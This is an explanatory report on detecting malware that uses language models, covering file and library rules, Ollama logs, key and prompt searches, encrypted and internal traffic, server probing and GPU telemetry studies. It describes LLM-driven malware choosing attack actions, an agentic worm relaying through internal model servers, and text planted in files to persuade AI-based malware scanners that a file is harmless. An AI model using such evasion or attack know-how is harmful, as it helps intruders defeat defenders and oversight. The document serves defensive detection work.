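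The third option is to record which libraries, or files of shared code, a process loads. A program that performs inference often loads a recognisable one, such as ONNX Runtime. Sysmon can log this as event 7 if an administrator turns it on, and the record links the model's use to a particular program. The Dreadnode prototype is the obvious test case because it brought no model file for defenders to find. It used ONNX Runtime with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, according to *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025). A program that loads ONNX Runtime with no apparent need for AI would be worth checking.

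More and more programs have a legitimate need to load an inference library. AMD's *Windows Local AI* describes Windows ML, a part of Windows that gives applications a shared copy of ONNX Runtime, so a load event may just mean that a photo editor is removing a background. Monitoring load events also misses programs with the inference code built in, because they load no separate library. And if an agent sends its prompts to Ollama, Ollama loads the library, so the record names Ollama instead of the agent.

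| What the rule checks | What it can find | What it misses | Typical harmless match |
|---|---|---|---|
| File name | New files with a standard ending | Ollama's weights, renamed files, unlisted formats | A developer's download |
| File path | Anything in a runtime's usual folder | Models stored elsewhere | An unrelated file with a similar path |
| First bytes | GGUF and safetensors files under any name | Encrypted or compressed files, unknown formats | A developer's download |
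| Libraries loaded | A program performing inference, whatever the file | Programs with built-in inference code, agents that query a separate runtime | An ordinary application with an AI feature |

The best way to find a model that the attacker brings is probably to select files by size and then identify them by their first bytes. Library records are more useful for finding models that were already on a machine, but only if few programs on that machine use AI.

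### What the runtime's own records add

When a runtime is present, defenders may be able to tell from its logs and settings who has been using it. To analyse PromptLock, Splunk ran the prototype on a Windows 11 virtual machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and redirected its requests to a local copy of Ollama. Splunk then searched Ollama's logs for suspicious patterns and found 57 events that looked like an attacker trying out several models, 55 unusual start-ups, and 90 signs that the machine was running out of resources.

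Those numbers are poor evidence that logs can reveal an attack. The model's file alone was 13 gigabytes, so it isn't surprising that a 16-gigabyte machine struggled. The researchers blamed the limited test environment for delays and timeouts, which forced them to submit the prototype's prompts by hand. The prototype may not have caused the downloads of several models, because none of the three addresses it contacts is for fetching models. Two are for stolen data and one is for Ollama's chat interface. The test also had no comparison with a machine in normal use. Splunk acknowledges that automated software updates or weak hardware could produce the same patterns, and advises security teams to learn what is normal for their own systems first.

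Ollama's settings may be more informative than error counts. According to its documentation, Ollama normally accepts requests only from its own machine. An administrator can open it to other computers with the OLLAMA_HOST setting, and staff may do so to share a model with colleagues. But it is unusual for a receptionist's PC to start answering model requests from elsewhere in the network, and weaker infected machines in the Toronto worm's design rely on that kind of service. A second setting, OLLAMA_MODELS, gives the folder that holds the weights, so checking it can reveal weights that a search of the default location could miss.

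An analyst can also check which models the runtime has loaded. By default, Ollama keeps a model in memory for five minutes after a request, and the command "ollama ps" lists each loaded model, its size, and the time left before Ollama unloads it. An analyst who reaches the machine within those five minutes can see which model somebody has just used, but after that has to rely on the logs.

### When there is no new file

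All the file rules depend on the attacker adding something to the disk. In 2025, Oesch and colleagues expected attackers to instead use models already on people's devices.

Chrome's built-in model, for example, is a file called weights.bin in a folder called OptGuideOnDeviceModel, according to 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026). None of the name patterns in Splunk's file rule matches it. A pattern for every .bin file would match it, but also a huge number of files unrelated to AI. A more specific pattern would be easy to write, but it would find the model on every PC where Chrome has installed it. The file's arrival is also weak evidence of an attack, because the first download usually starts when a website or other program requests one of the browser's AI functions, according to Google.

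Windows presents a similar problem. Flores and colleagues wrote that Phi-3-mini would come with Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category of computers built for local AI. Microsoft describes a related model, Phi Silica, as the on-device language model for applications on these machines. An attacker who uses either one doesn't add a model file. Clark quotes Dreadnode as pointing out that the attacker doesn't add an inference library either. An attacker also adds neither when using a runtime and model that the organisation has approved and installed.

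An organisation can reduce this problem by removing models that nobody needs. Google says that Chrome deletes its model if a company policy disables the feature. An intruder then has one fewer model to use, and defenders can more easily notice any model file that appears later. The drawback is that the model also supports Chrome's scam detection, which Google calls an important security feature, according to 9to5Google.

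A file search also has to include any shared model server inside the network, where large model files are expected. If the model runs outside the network, the defender has to look for the connection to it instead.

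## Can defenders spot malware that calls a model over the network?

Malware that calls a remote model doesn't store the model's weights on the victim's disk, but it still needs the model's address and a prompt to send. Researchers have found several of the known examples by searching files for those details. Finding the same malware in network traffic is harder because encryption hides the request and many ordinary programs contact the same services.

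### What the malware has to contain

Malware that calls a model over the network needs the address of a model service and usually a key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. It also needs a prompt, and code that turns the model's reply into something the malware can use. The malware's author can leave some of these out of the file and have the malware download them later. But then the malware needs a download address, and defenders already look for addresses like that.

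The malware's prompt and the code that handles the model's replies can be very distinctive. According to SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote*, CLOSEDQUORUM's prompt describes each of its four models as an "advanced malware strategist". The malware accepts votes only as small objects in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with values such as "steal", "inject" and "persist".

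Finding such code doesn't prove that the model matters to the attack. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes samples that send GPT-3.5-Turbo the machine's operating system, architecture and user name, and request a wait time between 1,000 and 5,000 milliseconds. The malware then waits that long, or two seconds if it gets no answer, but a random wait time would work just as well.

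An API key is useful to defenders even after an attack has begun, because the provider can cancel it and cut off every copy of the malware that uses it.

### Searching for keys and prompts

*LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro (September 2025), presents two ways to search for these traces in bulk. Their team, SentinelLABS (the research group of the security company SentinelOne), searched VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus programs to check.

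The team first searched for keys, which have a recognisable format. Some of Anthropic's begin with "sk-ant-api03", according to Red Hot Cyber's *First malware with integrated GPT-4 discovered*. OpenAI's contain an identifier in Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. The team wrote rules for these formats in YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns, and ran them on a year of uploads. The rules matched more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

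Most of these files were harmless. *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) describes them as mainly leaks, and Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* attributes them to developers' mistakes. A rule that matches so many harmless files isn't useful for raising alerts by itself. The team narrowed the results by focusing on files with several keys, since malware may carry spares.

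In the second search, the team looked for prompts inside programs and used a small language model to judge whether each was malicious. Through the two searches, the team found MalTerminal, a previously unreported set of tools. Its main program uses GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine. The program relies on an outdated version of OpenAI's interface, so SentinelLABS thinks it may be the earliest malware of this kind. The team found no sign that anyone had deployed MalTerminal, so LAMEHUG remains the earliest reported in real use.

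Prompt searches also match legitimate tools, because honest security testers write prompts about breaking into computers too. This search turned up an assistant for penetration testers, a benchmark for red teams (people hired to attack an organisation as a test) and tools for finding software flaws. The number of matches doesn't give recall, because nobody knows how many malicious files the rules missed.

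The best-known cases suggest that the key search would miss a lot:

| Malware | Model service it calls | Key | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | OpenAI | In the file | In the file |
| LAMEHUG | Hugging Face | Splunk reported none | Fixed text |
| PromptLock | Ollama or a compatible service | Ollama needs none by default | In the file |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Up to four commercial services | Placeholders in the public copy | In the file |
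| VOLTA-AUTODOXER | OpenRouter | Encrypted | About 240 words of instructions |

Fishbein notes that Splunk reported no key in LAMEHUG, though it may still contain one. Fishbein also notes that a service called Pollinations.ai answers basic requests without a key. Help Net Security quotes Talos as saying that VOLTA's encryption is not "meaningful", but the encryption would probably still defeat a plain-text search. The rule Delamotte describes in *LLM Malware In the Wild* also covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would miss keys for other providers. Prompts seem better to search for than keys, because every program in the table contains a prompt.

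### CAIRN's three tiers

Cisco Talos released a broader search tool, CAIRN, in September 2026. Fetterman explains that it searches metadata about each sample, such as text extracted from the file, labels from antivirus programs, and the file's behaviour in a sandbox (an isolated machine for running suspicious programs). CAIRN never downloads or runs the suspicious file itself.

Up to 24 filters pick out candidates. One looks for the addresses of model providers, another for Python code that loads common AI libraries, and another for tool-call syntax near terms associated with attacks. Another looks for text meant to persuade AI-based malware scanners that a file is harmless. Talos traced one such text to a red-team instructor, according to Help Net Security, and it appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. When attackers copy from each other like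 this, a single search pattern can find programs by several authors.

CAIRN then sorts the candidates into three tiers:

- Tier 1 establishes only that a sample contains AI-related text, such as a provider's address. A harmless chat program would qualify.
- Tier 2 adds context. It requires a combination of traces that suggests the program really uses AI in an attack, for example signs of a known method for controlling malware remotely.
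- Tier 3 assigns the sample to a named malware family, using fingerprints that researchers have already confirmed.

Tier 3 gives the most certainty but can't identify a malware family that nobody has analysed. Only the first two tiers can detect new malware, and an analyst still needs to check what they flag.

Fetterman expected to find dozens of documented malware families when he began, but found nine, several of them researchers' prototypes, according to Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026). After months of work with CAIRN, he identified 20 more samples that nobody had reported publicly. Talos' definition of AI-integrated malware also includes programs that steal AI credentials or attack AI systems, so some of the 20 may not call a model.

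Few AI-related samples seem to reach real victims. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) looked for 405 of them on customers' machines and found 12. Eight were variants of FunkSec, ransomware that a model probably helped to write, and the other four were conventional malware with some connection to AI in how attackers wrote or delivered it. Unit 42 describes none of the 12 as calling a model while running. But its records from customers' machines end in June 2025, a month before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG. It also searched for exact hashes, so it would have missed rebuilt copies. The study is therefore weak evidence about how common malware like CLOSEDQUORUM is in 2026.

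### What an encrypted call gives away

These searches mostly examine collections of uploaded files, but a company under attack may have only the record of a connection. Commercial model services encrypt their traffic, which hides the prompt, the reply, the API key and the part of the web address after the service's name.

A network monitor can usually still record the domain name the machine looked up. It can also record the IP address and each packet's time, size and direction. Canale and Soulis' detector gets the domain names from the machine's own cache of recent lookups.

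The IP address often reveals little. Many services use a content delivery network, a company whose servers handle traffic for many websites, so blocking one of its addresses may also block unrelated sites. The domain name is more specific, but it is less informative when the malware uses an aggregator such as OpenRouter. VOLTA can try models from three companies through OpenRouter, and a monitor would record the same destination each time. If the malware uses a relay, a server that passes requests on, the domain name may have no apparent connection with AI.

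SC Media reports that Talos considers it impractical to block the domains CLOSEDQUORUM uses, because they belong to legitimate services. But a company that has approved only one AI provider can block the others without much trouble. Blocking three of CLOSEDQUORUM's four providers probably wouldn't stop it, though, since it counts the votes of whichever models answer.

Talos instead recommends looking for combinations of behaviour, such as an unfamiliar Windows program contacting an AI service, similar requests to several models within a short time, or messages to the chat service Discord from a process that also injects code into other programs. Detecting the first requires records from the machine itself, because a network monitor doesn't show which program opened a connection. The second fits CLOSEDQUORUM well, but it also fits a developer comparing models, and it misses VOLTA, which sends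 everything to one service.

Even the program's name can mislead defenders. One LAMEHUG sample posed as an image generator, and Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* shows that it did generate images through Hugging Face while a separate part of the program carried out the attack. If an analyst had asked the victim about the connection to an AI service, the victim would have had an innocent explanation.

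Monitoring still has some value despite these difficulties. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* recommends giving priority to detecting abuse of legitimate AI services, having found no confirmed public case of malware that runs its own model on a victim's machine. That priority seems sensible for a team with limited time.

### A false chat request

Akamai, a content delivery and security company, found malware that disguises its traffic as requests to a model. The malware first tries to contact a fixed IP address. If this fails, it sends web requests to a server on Tencent's cloud, at a path ending in /v1/chat/completions. OpenAI introduced that path for its chat models and many other providers copied it, so in a log the requests look like they come from a program using a chatbot.

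The malware's request lacked three parts of a genuine one: an Authorization header with the key, a "model" field that names the model, and a "messages" field that holds the conversation. It sent a single scrambled string instead, which Akamai decoded and found to be what looked like a first report on the victim's machine. The server's replies didn't follow the usual format either, and contained instructions for the malware, such as running a command or taking a screenshot. Akamai can't rule out that a model wrote those instructions, but believes the attackers chose the URL path as camouflage.

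Akamai recommends that defenders look for requests with missing or malformed fields, especially when they go to unusual domains. To learn how regular genuine traffic is, it examined 151 endpoints among its customers. They all used a similar format, even though no formal standard exists, but some had "query" instead of "messages", so a strict rule would flag them by mistake. A missing API key is also weak evidence, because Ollama and some free services don't require one.

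The check works only if the monitor can read the request. For encrypted traffic, the organisation has to route connections through a proxy that decrypts them, inspects them and encrypts them again. This also lets the security team read whatever staff type into a chatbot. Akamai found the malware by analysing a file that VirusTotal had already marked as malicious, so the case doesn't show that a company would have noticed the malware in its traffic.

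By contrast, SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft reported, used OpenAI's real interface as its command channel, according to Akamai. OpenAI's interface presumably accepted the requests as valid, so a search for missing fields would be unlikely to expose them. An analyst would do better to ask which program was contacting OpenAI and why, while OpenAI could examine the account behind the API key.

This kind of traffic can come from an attack in which no model makes any decisions. An investigator who finds chat requests in a log has to find out what the responses contained before calling the attack AI-driven.

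### Requests between internal machines

A monitor at the organisation's internet connection doesn't record requests between internal machines, which the Toronto worm's design relies on.

The port number is the quickest clue. Ollama's default port, 11434, is unusual enough to be worth searching for. The llama.cpp server normally uses 8080, and vLLM, a runtime common on large graphics servers, uses 8000, but many ordinary web applications use those ports too. Administrators can change any of these defaults.

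The form of the request is more specific. Ollama accepts requests at paths such as /api/chat and /api/generate, and all three programs also accept them at /v1/chat/completions. By default they don't encrypt this traffic, so an internal monitor may be able to read the path, the model's name and even the prompt. This readable traffic would be much better evidence than an encrypted call to a provider, because the prompt may contain the attacker's goal.

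But the monitor has to be somewhere the traffic passes. Two PCs on the same part of an office network can exchange requests without going through a firewall. Network segmentation divides the network into zones with firewalls between them, so a request from an office PC to a graphics server in another zone has to go through a firewall, where the organisation can record or block it.

Segmentation also gives the security team a simple rule to enforce. Suppose only two application servers may query the company's model server. A request from a receptionist's PC then breaks the rule whatever the prompt contains, so nobody has to judge whether the request is malicious. Akamai recommends restrictions of this kind and sells a product that helps set them by analysing a network's normal connections.

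The Toronto worm might have broken such a rule many times, because it made hundreds of requests to its model for each target. Its test network had no segments, so the experiment can't show how much segmentation would have helped. Segmentation wouldn't help if the intruder controlled a machine with permission to use the model server, or if the two infected machines were in the same zone. Endpoint records might then be the only evidence of the connection.

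### Would a hidden model server answer a probe?

Even if the address of an attacker's model server is on no list and the defender can't decrypt its traffic, the defender could still detect it from the timing and size of packets. Chat services often stream their replies, sending each piece of text as the model produces it, which creates a long run of small packets. If every packet holds one token and the service adds no padding, the packet sizes also reveal roughly how long each token is.

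An agent's traffic would also follow a pattern. The agent sends a prompt, receives a streamed reply, leaves the connection quiet while it runs a command, and then sends a longer prompt. A coding assistant would produce much the same pattern, so this could at best reveal that a program was using a model. A service that pads its packets or groups several tokens would be harder to recognise.

Cryptocurrency mining provides a large test of whether defenders can recognise encrypted traffic by the size, timing and order of its packets. A mining program stays connected to a mining pool, a server that hands out calculations and collects the results. In *MineShark*, Xi, Fu and colleagues built a detector for the repeated exchange of jobs, results and confirmations. It records these features for packets in groups of 50, and a neural network looks for the pattern without reading the contents.

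In a test on recorded traffic, half of it mining and half normal, the basic version of MineShark had a recall of 94.8% and a false positive rate of 0.3%. The team then ran MineShark on a university's internet connection, which produced about 10,000 groups of packets per second. At that volume, a 0.3% false positive rate would mean about 30 false alarms every second, far too many for people to check.

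MineShark therefore checks its alerts in stages. First it discards addresses where most of the flagged connections resembled mining only briefly. This step alone cuts false alarms from the order of 100,000 a day to the order of 100. It then ranks the remaining addresses by how long the connections last, how closely they resemble mining, and how many internal machines use them at the same time. Finally, it sends suspicious addresses a request that imitates mining software, and any server that replies like a mining pool is almost certainly one. It normally probes each suspicious address once, with a limit of about 100 addresses a day, and the team received no complaints.

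Together, the automatic checks removed more than 99.3% of false alarms. Over ten months in 2023, MineShark found 105 mining pools before the commercial systems on the same network did. It was ahead by an average of five days for unencrypted mining and 19 days for encrypted mining.

*CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also combines a traffic classifier with probes, and reports that probing reduces false positives from about 30% to below 5%. The 30% figure is what the paper calls an industry average, so this isn't a direct before-and-after comparison. The paper's normal traffic comes from a 2017 dataset, which predates today's chat services.

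The same approach could confirm some hidden model servers. A defender can request a list of models from a suspected server, using /api/tags for Ollama or /v1/models for many others. If the server returns a list, it is almost certainly a model server, and the request uses almost none of its computing time. This should work well for the exposed servers that attackers use without permission, because those respond to requests from anyone.

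An attacker's private model server is harder to identify by probing than a public mining pool. A public pool has to respond to unknown clients because they do its mining, but a private server can require a key or accept requests only from certain addresses. A failed probe therefore doesn't rule out a model server. Xi and colleagues face a milder version of this problem when a probe uses the wrong port or format.

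A successful probe is also less conclusive for a model server than for a mining pool. An organisation that bans mining can treat every mining pool as a violation, but a model server may belong to a data scientist or to a legitimate AI company that the security team hasn't heard of. The probe doesn't show who is using the model or for what purpose.

MineShark monitors only traffic to the internet, so finding an internal model server this way would require sensors inside the network. Once the team suspects one of its own machines, logging in to inspect it is more reliable than probing it. The team may have to log in anyway if the runtime accepts requests only from its own machine, as Ollama does by default, because a probe from another machine would get no answer. The model would still use the machine's processor and memory.

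## Does a running model show in processor, memory and power use?

A running model shows in a machine's hardware readings. It occupies several gigabytes of memory while loaded, and it raises power use whenever it processes a prompt or generates a reply. In laboratories, researchers have used such readings to recognise AI training and cryptocurrency mining with high accuracy. There is less evidence on language-model inference, and none of the experiments described here measured an agent carrying out an intrusion.

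### Reading the prompt, then writing the reply

Once the model's weights are loaded into memory, preferably on a graphics processor (GPU), inference runs in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the processor works through all the prompt's tokens together. It can use each weight for many tokens at once, so prefill's speed depends on how fast the processor can calculate.

In the second phase, called decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) explains that each new token requires loading all the weights from memory again. The speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, which is how much data the memory can deliver per second. This gives a simple ceiling:

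tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A 4.5-gigabyte model can write at most 200 tokens per second on a GPU whose memory delivers 900 gigabytes per second. On a laptop without such a GPU, whose memory delivers 90 gigabytes per second, the limit is 20 tokens per second. A 300-token reply would take at least 1.5 seconds on the GPU and 15 seconds on the laptop, so a monitor that samples infrequently is more likely to catch the model on the laptop.

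Real models run below this ceiling. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured 22 tokens per second from a model with 32 billion parameters on one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the A100 can read about 2,000 gigabytes per second, so the ceiling was about 31 tokens per second.

The formula also needs adjusting in two common situations. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token. One that Wang and colleagues tested uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters, so its ceiling is much higher than the formula gives using its full file size. A server that answers several people at once can use each weight it loads for all their replies, which raises its total output but not the speed of any single reply.

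Writing a reply usually takes a model far more time and energy than reading the prompt. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the A100 needed 1.24 seconds to read a prompt of 4,096 tokens and about 45 milliseconds to write each token, so it could read the whole prompt in the time it took to write about 27 tokens. In another test, Wang and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens, and the energy needed for a 256-token reply hardly changed, but each additional token of reply used about 1.72 joules. According to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026), reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, spend an even larger share of their time writing.

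Utilisation and power readings can show that a GPU is working, but they don't easily show what it is working on. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the arithmetic units sit idle during writing because each weight they receive is used only once before the next token. NVIDIA's standard utilisation counter measures the share of time in which the GPU was running anything at all, so it can show nearly 100% while much of the chip is waiting for data. Power is also an imprecise guide, since *HAWK* (2026) reports that a GPU's power use does not closely follow how efficiently it calculates in the two phases.

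### The bursts and pauses of an agent

An agent has to wait for each command to finish before it can send the model another prompt. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured how these waits affected power and processor use when a coding agent worked on 50 software tasks, using a 27-billion-parameter model on a server with two GPUs. The GPUs together drew about 800 watts while the model generated text and about 150 watts while the agent ran a command or read a file. Their utilisation swung between nearly 100% and nearly 0%. The server's main processor (CPU) stayed active during the pauses because it was running the agent's commands.

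A cryptocurrency miner's load is steady because it repeats the same calculation for as long as it runs. Much AI training is similarly steady. An agent's load should be less steady than either, at least on a machine that does nothing else.

The length of the pauses depends on what the agent is doing. *SAGA* (2026) gives figures from agents in commercial use. Half of their web requests finished within 0.85 seconds, but one in a hundred took 45 seconds or more. Running code took 0.2 seconds on average and up to 30 seconds when the agent had to compile a program. *IdleSpec* (2026) found that pauses within a single task ranged from shorter than one reasoning step to more than ten times as long as one. An intruder's agent would presumably also pause while waiting for a network scan or login attempt to finish.

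A slow monitor could easily miss these pauses. In the test by Luo and colleagues, the GPUs averaged 785 watts, close to their level during generation, so the pauses can't have taken up much of the time. A monitor that stored one average per minute might have recorded an almost constant load. It would still have shown that the GPUs were busy, because an average task took about 35 minutes, judging by the energy figures.

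Model training can also cause bursts of GPU use. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tracks GPU use while an AI agent carries out six AI development tasks. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a model, kept all four GPUs busy most consistently. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, used them in frequent short bursts. A security team that treated bursts as a sign of an agent would also flag some training and every coding assistant that uses a local model.

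An intruder's bursts of activity may not be visible in the power use of a shared model server. Luo and colleagues also tested their server with ordinary chat requests. GPU power rose from 662 watts at one request per second to 792 watts at four, but only to 802 watts at sixteen. If a company's server were already this busy, an intruder's prompts would hardly change its power use, and the security team would have to rely on the server's request log.

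Memory use is a steadier sign than power because the weights stay loaded during pauses in the model's work. Ollama keeps an unused model in memory for five minutes, and the pauses are usually much shorter than that. NVIDIA's management tool can show which process is using a GPU's memory. If several gigabytes stay occupied on an accountant's PC while the GPU's utilisation repeatedly rises and falls, an analyst has good reason to investigate that process. It may be a video editor, but its name is quick to check.

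### What built-in counters can recognise

Most recent research on recognising GPU workloads comes from AI governance rather than network security. Several proposals for regulating AI would limit large training runs or require them to be registered, so an inspector would need to know whether a GPU is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from nine measurements that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Reading these once a second doesn't noticeably slow the GPU, and they contain no prompts, weights or training data.

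The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a large data-centre GPU. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as mining, video processing or idling. They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. They then trained a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees.

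The classifier was right 98.2% of the time at telling training from everything else. One passage in the paper gives this as the accuracy on "training, inference, and non-ML workloads", which could be misread as three separate classes. The classifier caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. An inference run or a video game counts as correct if the classifier calls it "not training". The 98.2% is therefore of very little use to someone looking for an onsite attacker model, because the classifier could confuse inference with mining every time and still get the same score.

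Rahman and Tajdari also describe a two-step version that first decides whether the GPU is doing AI work, and then whether that work is training. Together, the two steps would identify inference, which is what a defender needs, but the 98.2% figure doesn't measure how well they do so.

The researchers also left one ordinary workload out of the training data and tested the classifier on it. Accuracy averaged 97.6%, so the method can cope with unfamiliar software. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU did worse with unfamiliar hardware, and were often right less than half the time on data-centre GPUs. But when the researchers trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, accuracy was above 99%. A company would therefore need recordings from a range of machines, or a classifier trained by someone who had them.

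The study also shows why a detector has to follow the load over time, rather than rely on a single snapshot, to tell training from inference. The researchers compared training with 286 other set-ups, mostly inference, by arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a processor performs for each byte it reads from memory. About 35% of these set-ups fell within the range for training. Reading a long prompt can look almost exactly like training by this measure, while writing a reply looks quite different.

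Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, come closer to network security. They propose a separate monitoring chip attached to the main AI chip. To show what it could detect, they recorded 20 measurements ten times a second on an L40S, another NVIDIA data-centre GPU, under six conditions:

| Condition | What the GPU was doing | Reported utilisation | Average power |
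|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Nothing | 0% | 44.6 W |
| Training | Large matrix multiplications without a break | 99.7% | 348.9 W |
| Inference | A two-layer network, with pauses | 0% | Below 90 W |
| Mining | A stand-in for mining software | 0% | 87.2 W |
| Data theft | Repeatedly copying 1 gigabyte out of GPU memory | 0% | 33.6 W |
| RowHammer | Repeated reads meant to corrupt nearby memory cells | 100% | 237 W |

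Benda and colleagues conclude that combining several measurements can separate all six conditions. Clock speed, for example, fell to its minimum during the data theft and was high during inference. But they compared averages and plots, and did not train a classifier or report accuracy. Two of the conditions also may not represent real workloads well. A two-layer network is tiny compared with a language model, which has billions of weights to read for every token. The mining program reportedly ran the same multiplication as the training program, yet drew a quarter of the power and showed no utilisation. The most likely explanation may be that it wasn't running properly.

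The most useful result for a defender is probably that four of the six conditions showed 0% utilisation. A monitoring rule based only on this counter would have classed the GPU as idle while it ran the small inference job.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200, a data-centre GPU. They took 10 million samples per second for five seconds at a time. The probe needs no software on the machine.

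Researchers made 1,610 recordings, 930 of ordinary workloads and 680 of training that they had disguised. The ordinary recordings cover 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads. The classifier labelled recordings as training, inference or non-AI work, and it was correct 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Always answering "training" would have been correct 55% of the time.

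This is better evidence that inference has a recognisable pattern than a two-class result would be. But the inference in these recordings differs greatly from an agent's. The models read prompts repeatedly without pausing and never wrote a reply, so the recordings leave out the pauses between an agent's steps and the writing phase, where a model normally spends most of its time. The non-AI workloads were mostly short operations, such as sorting numbers or copying memory, also repeated in a loop. The study therefore can't show whether the probe would distinguish a working agent from a video call.

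Such a probe could be fairly cheap because it would not need a high sampling rate. Gargiulo and Kulp found that nearly all the useful information lay below 20 kilohertz, and when they kept one sample in 256, accuracy fell only to about 95%. Fitting a probe to every machine and keeping it in place would cost more than the probes themselves.

Disguised training was harder to recognise in both governance studies, especially when the disguise was new to the detector. Neither study tested disguised inference.

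### What hidden miners have taught defenders

Security teams have dealt for years with a similar problem, cryptocurrency mining software that criminals install on other people's machines. The criminals keep the cryptocurrency, while the victim pays for the electricity. Like a model that an attacker runs onsite, a miner makes heavy use of the victim's hardware, and the attacker wants to hide it.

Detectors for mining malware have done very well in laboratories. *SoK* (2021), a survey of this malware, reports that the published classifiers achieve near-perfect results. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) summarises one that detected 99.86% of GPU miners from fan speed, temperature, power, and processor and memory use. Tanana considers some of these measurements unreliable, since a GPU's temperature also depends on the room and on the paste between the chip and its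 cooler.

Tanana's own detector uses simpler rules. The miners he examined kept the GPU at least 85% busy and filled at least 96% of its memory, and their usage varied very little over time. Games and 3D software also used the GPU heavily, but less evenly. The detector found 8 of 10 mining configurations (80%) and wrongly flagged 1 of 5 legitimate programs (20%), a benchmark that pushes the GPU to its limit. With so few programs tested, one more false alarm would have raised the false positive rate to 40%. Tanana used ordinary mining software instead of live malware, and he leaves open whether the method would work on a GPU that is training an AI model at the same time.

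These rules wouldn't transfer well to detecting an agent. They treat an uneven load as a sign of legitimate software, but an agent's load is also uneven because it pauses. A small model may also leave much of the GPU's memory free.

*MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) looks for cryptocurrency mining on a GPU, using a magnetic sensor that costs about 3 dollars and is placed on the outside of the computer's case. Current in the GPU's power cables creates a magnetic field, which changes with the GPU's work. A mining program repeats its calculation so regularly that it produces a peak at a particular frequency, about 1,500 hertz on one GPU. The researchers used the GPU's specifications to narrow this frequency to a range, 827 to 1,628 hertz for that GPU, and the detector looked for the peak there. When they also knew the mining algorithm, they could estimate the frequency with an average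 error of 4.5%.

The detector was tested on about 19,000 recordings of cryptocurrency mining and 58,000 of harmless work, made on 14 GPU models. On average it caught 98.6% of the mining recordings, and its false positive rate stayed below 0.7% on every model. The harmless work consisted of 80 tasks, including games, physics simulations and 13 kinds of AI training, and 36 of the tasks used more than 99% of the GPU. The paper doesn't list language-model inference among the 80 tasks.

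A model writing a reply also repeats nearly the same work for every token, about 48 times a second in the reasoning tests by Luo and colleagues, so a magnetic sensor might pick up a distinctive rhythm. But the speed varies with the model, the hardware and the length of the prompt, and each reply may last only a few seconds. Xiao and colleagues also attribute the clear signal from mining to its particular combination of heavy calculation and heavy memory use, so inference may not be as easy to recognise.

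Mining can also show through its effect on other programs. Puspa and Chowdhury (2025), in *GPU in the Blind Spot*, ran a miner on the same GPU as software that analyses traffic video. The video software's frame rate fell by half, and power use rose by up to 90%. An attacker's model would also compete for the GPU, so the first sign might be a colleague complaining that their software has slowed down. Puspa and Chowdhury describe GPUs as among the least monitored components in transport systems.

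### A miner on an Ollama server

Akamai set up a decoy that looked like an open Ollama server, and attackers sent it requests meant to make Ollama download and run their program. The program mines cryptocurrency and gives the attackers remote control of the machine. Because the server was a decoy, the case doesn't show that the attack has worked on a real company.

The miner uses at most 50% of the CPU, so an alarm that goes off only when a processor is almost fully busy would miss it. GPU monitoring would also miss it, because this miner runs on the CPU. On a server that normally answers model requests, the extra load might not surprise an administrator. The miner's processes also have names similar to those of normal Linux system tasks, so a quick look at the process list may not reveal them.

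Other records are more revealing than processor use. The program runs commands under Ollama's user account, and Ollama rarely has a good reason to start other programs. It also adds a scheduled task that checks every 15 minutes whether the miner is running and restarts it if not. Either finding is enough to identify the problem. Akamai advises saving a copy of the machine's memory if the program is still running, because the copy may contain the encryption keys and the addresses of other machines in the attackers' network.

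The case also suggests that the operator of an onsite attacker model would probably care less about speed than about staying unnoticed, so defenders shouldn't expect the model to use all the power available. A threshold that worked on ordinary mining software in a laboratory may be far too high to detect malware written with monitoring in mind.

| Study | Instrument | What the detector had to separate | Result | Language-model inference in the test |
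|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in counters | Training from everything else | 98.2% accuracy | Yes, but counted as "not training" |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on the power cable | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy | Reading prompts only |
| Benda and colleagues | Twenty built-in measurements | Six conditions | No accuracy figure | No, a two-layer network |
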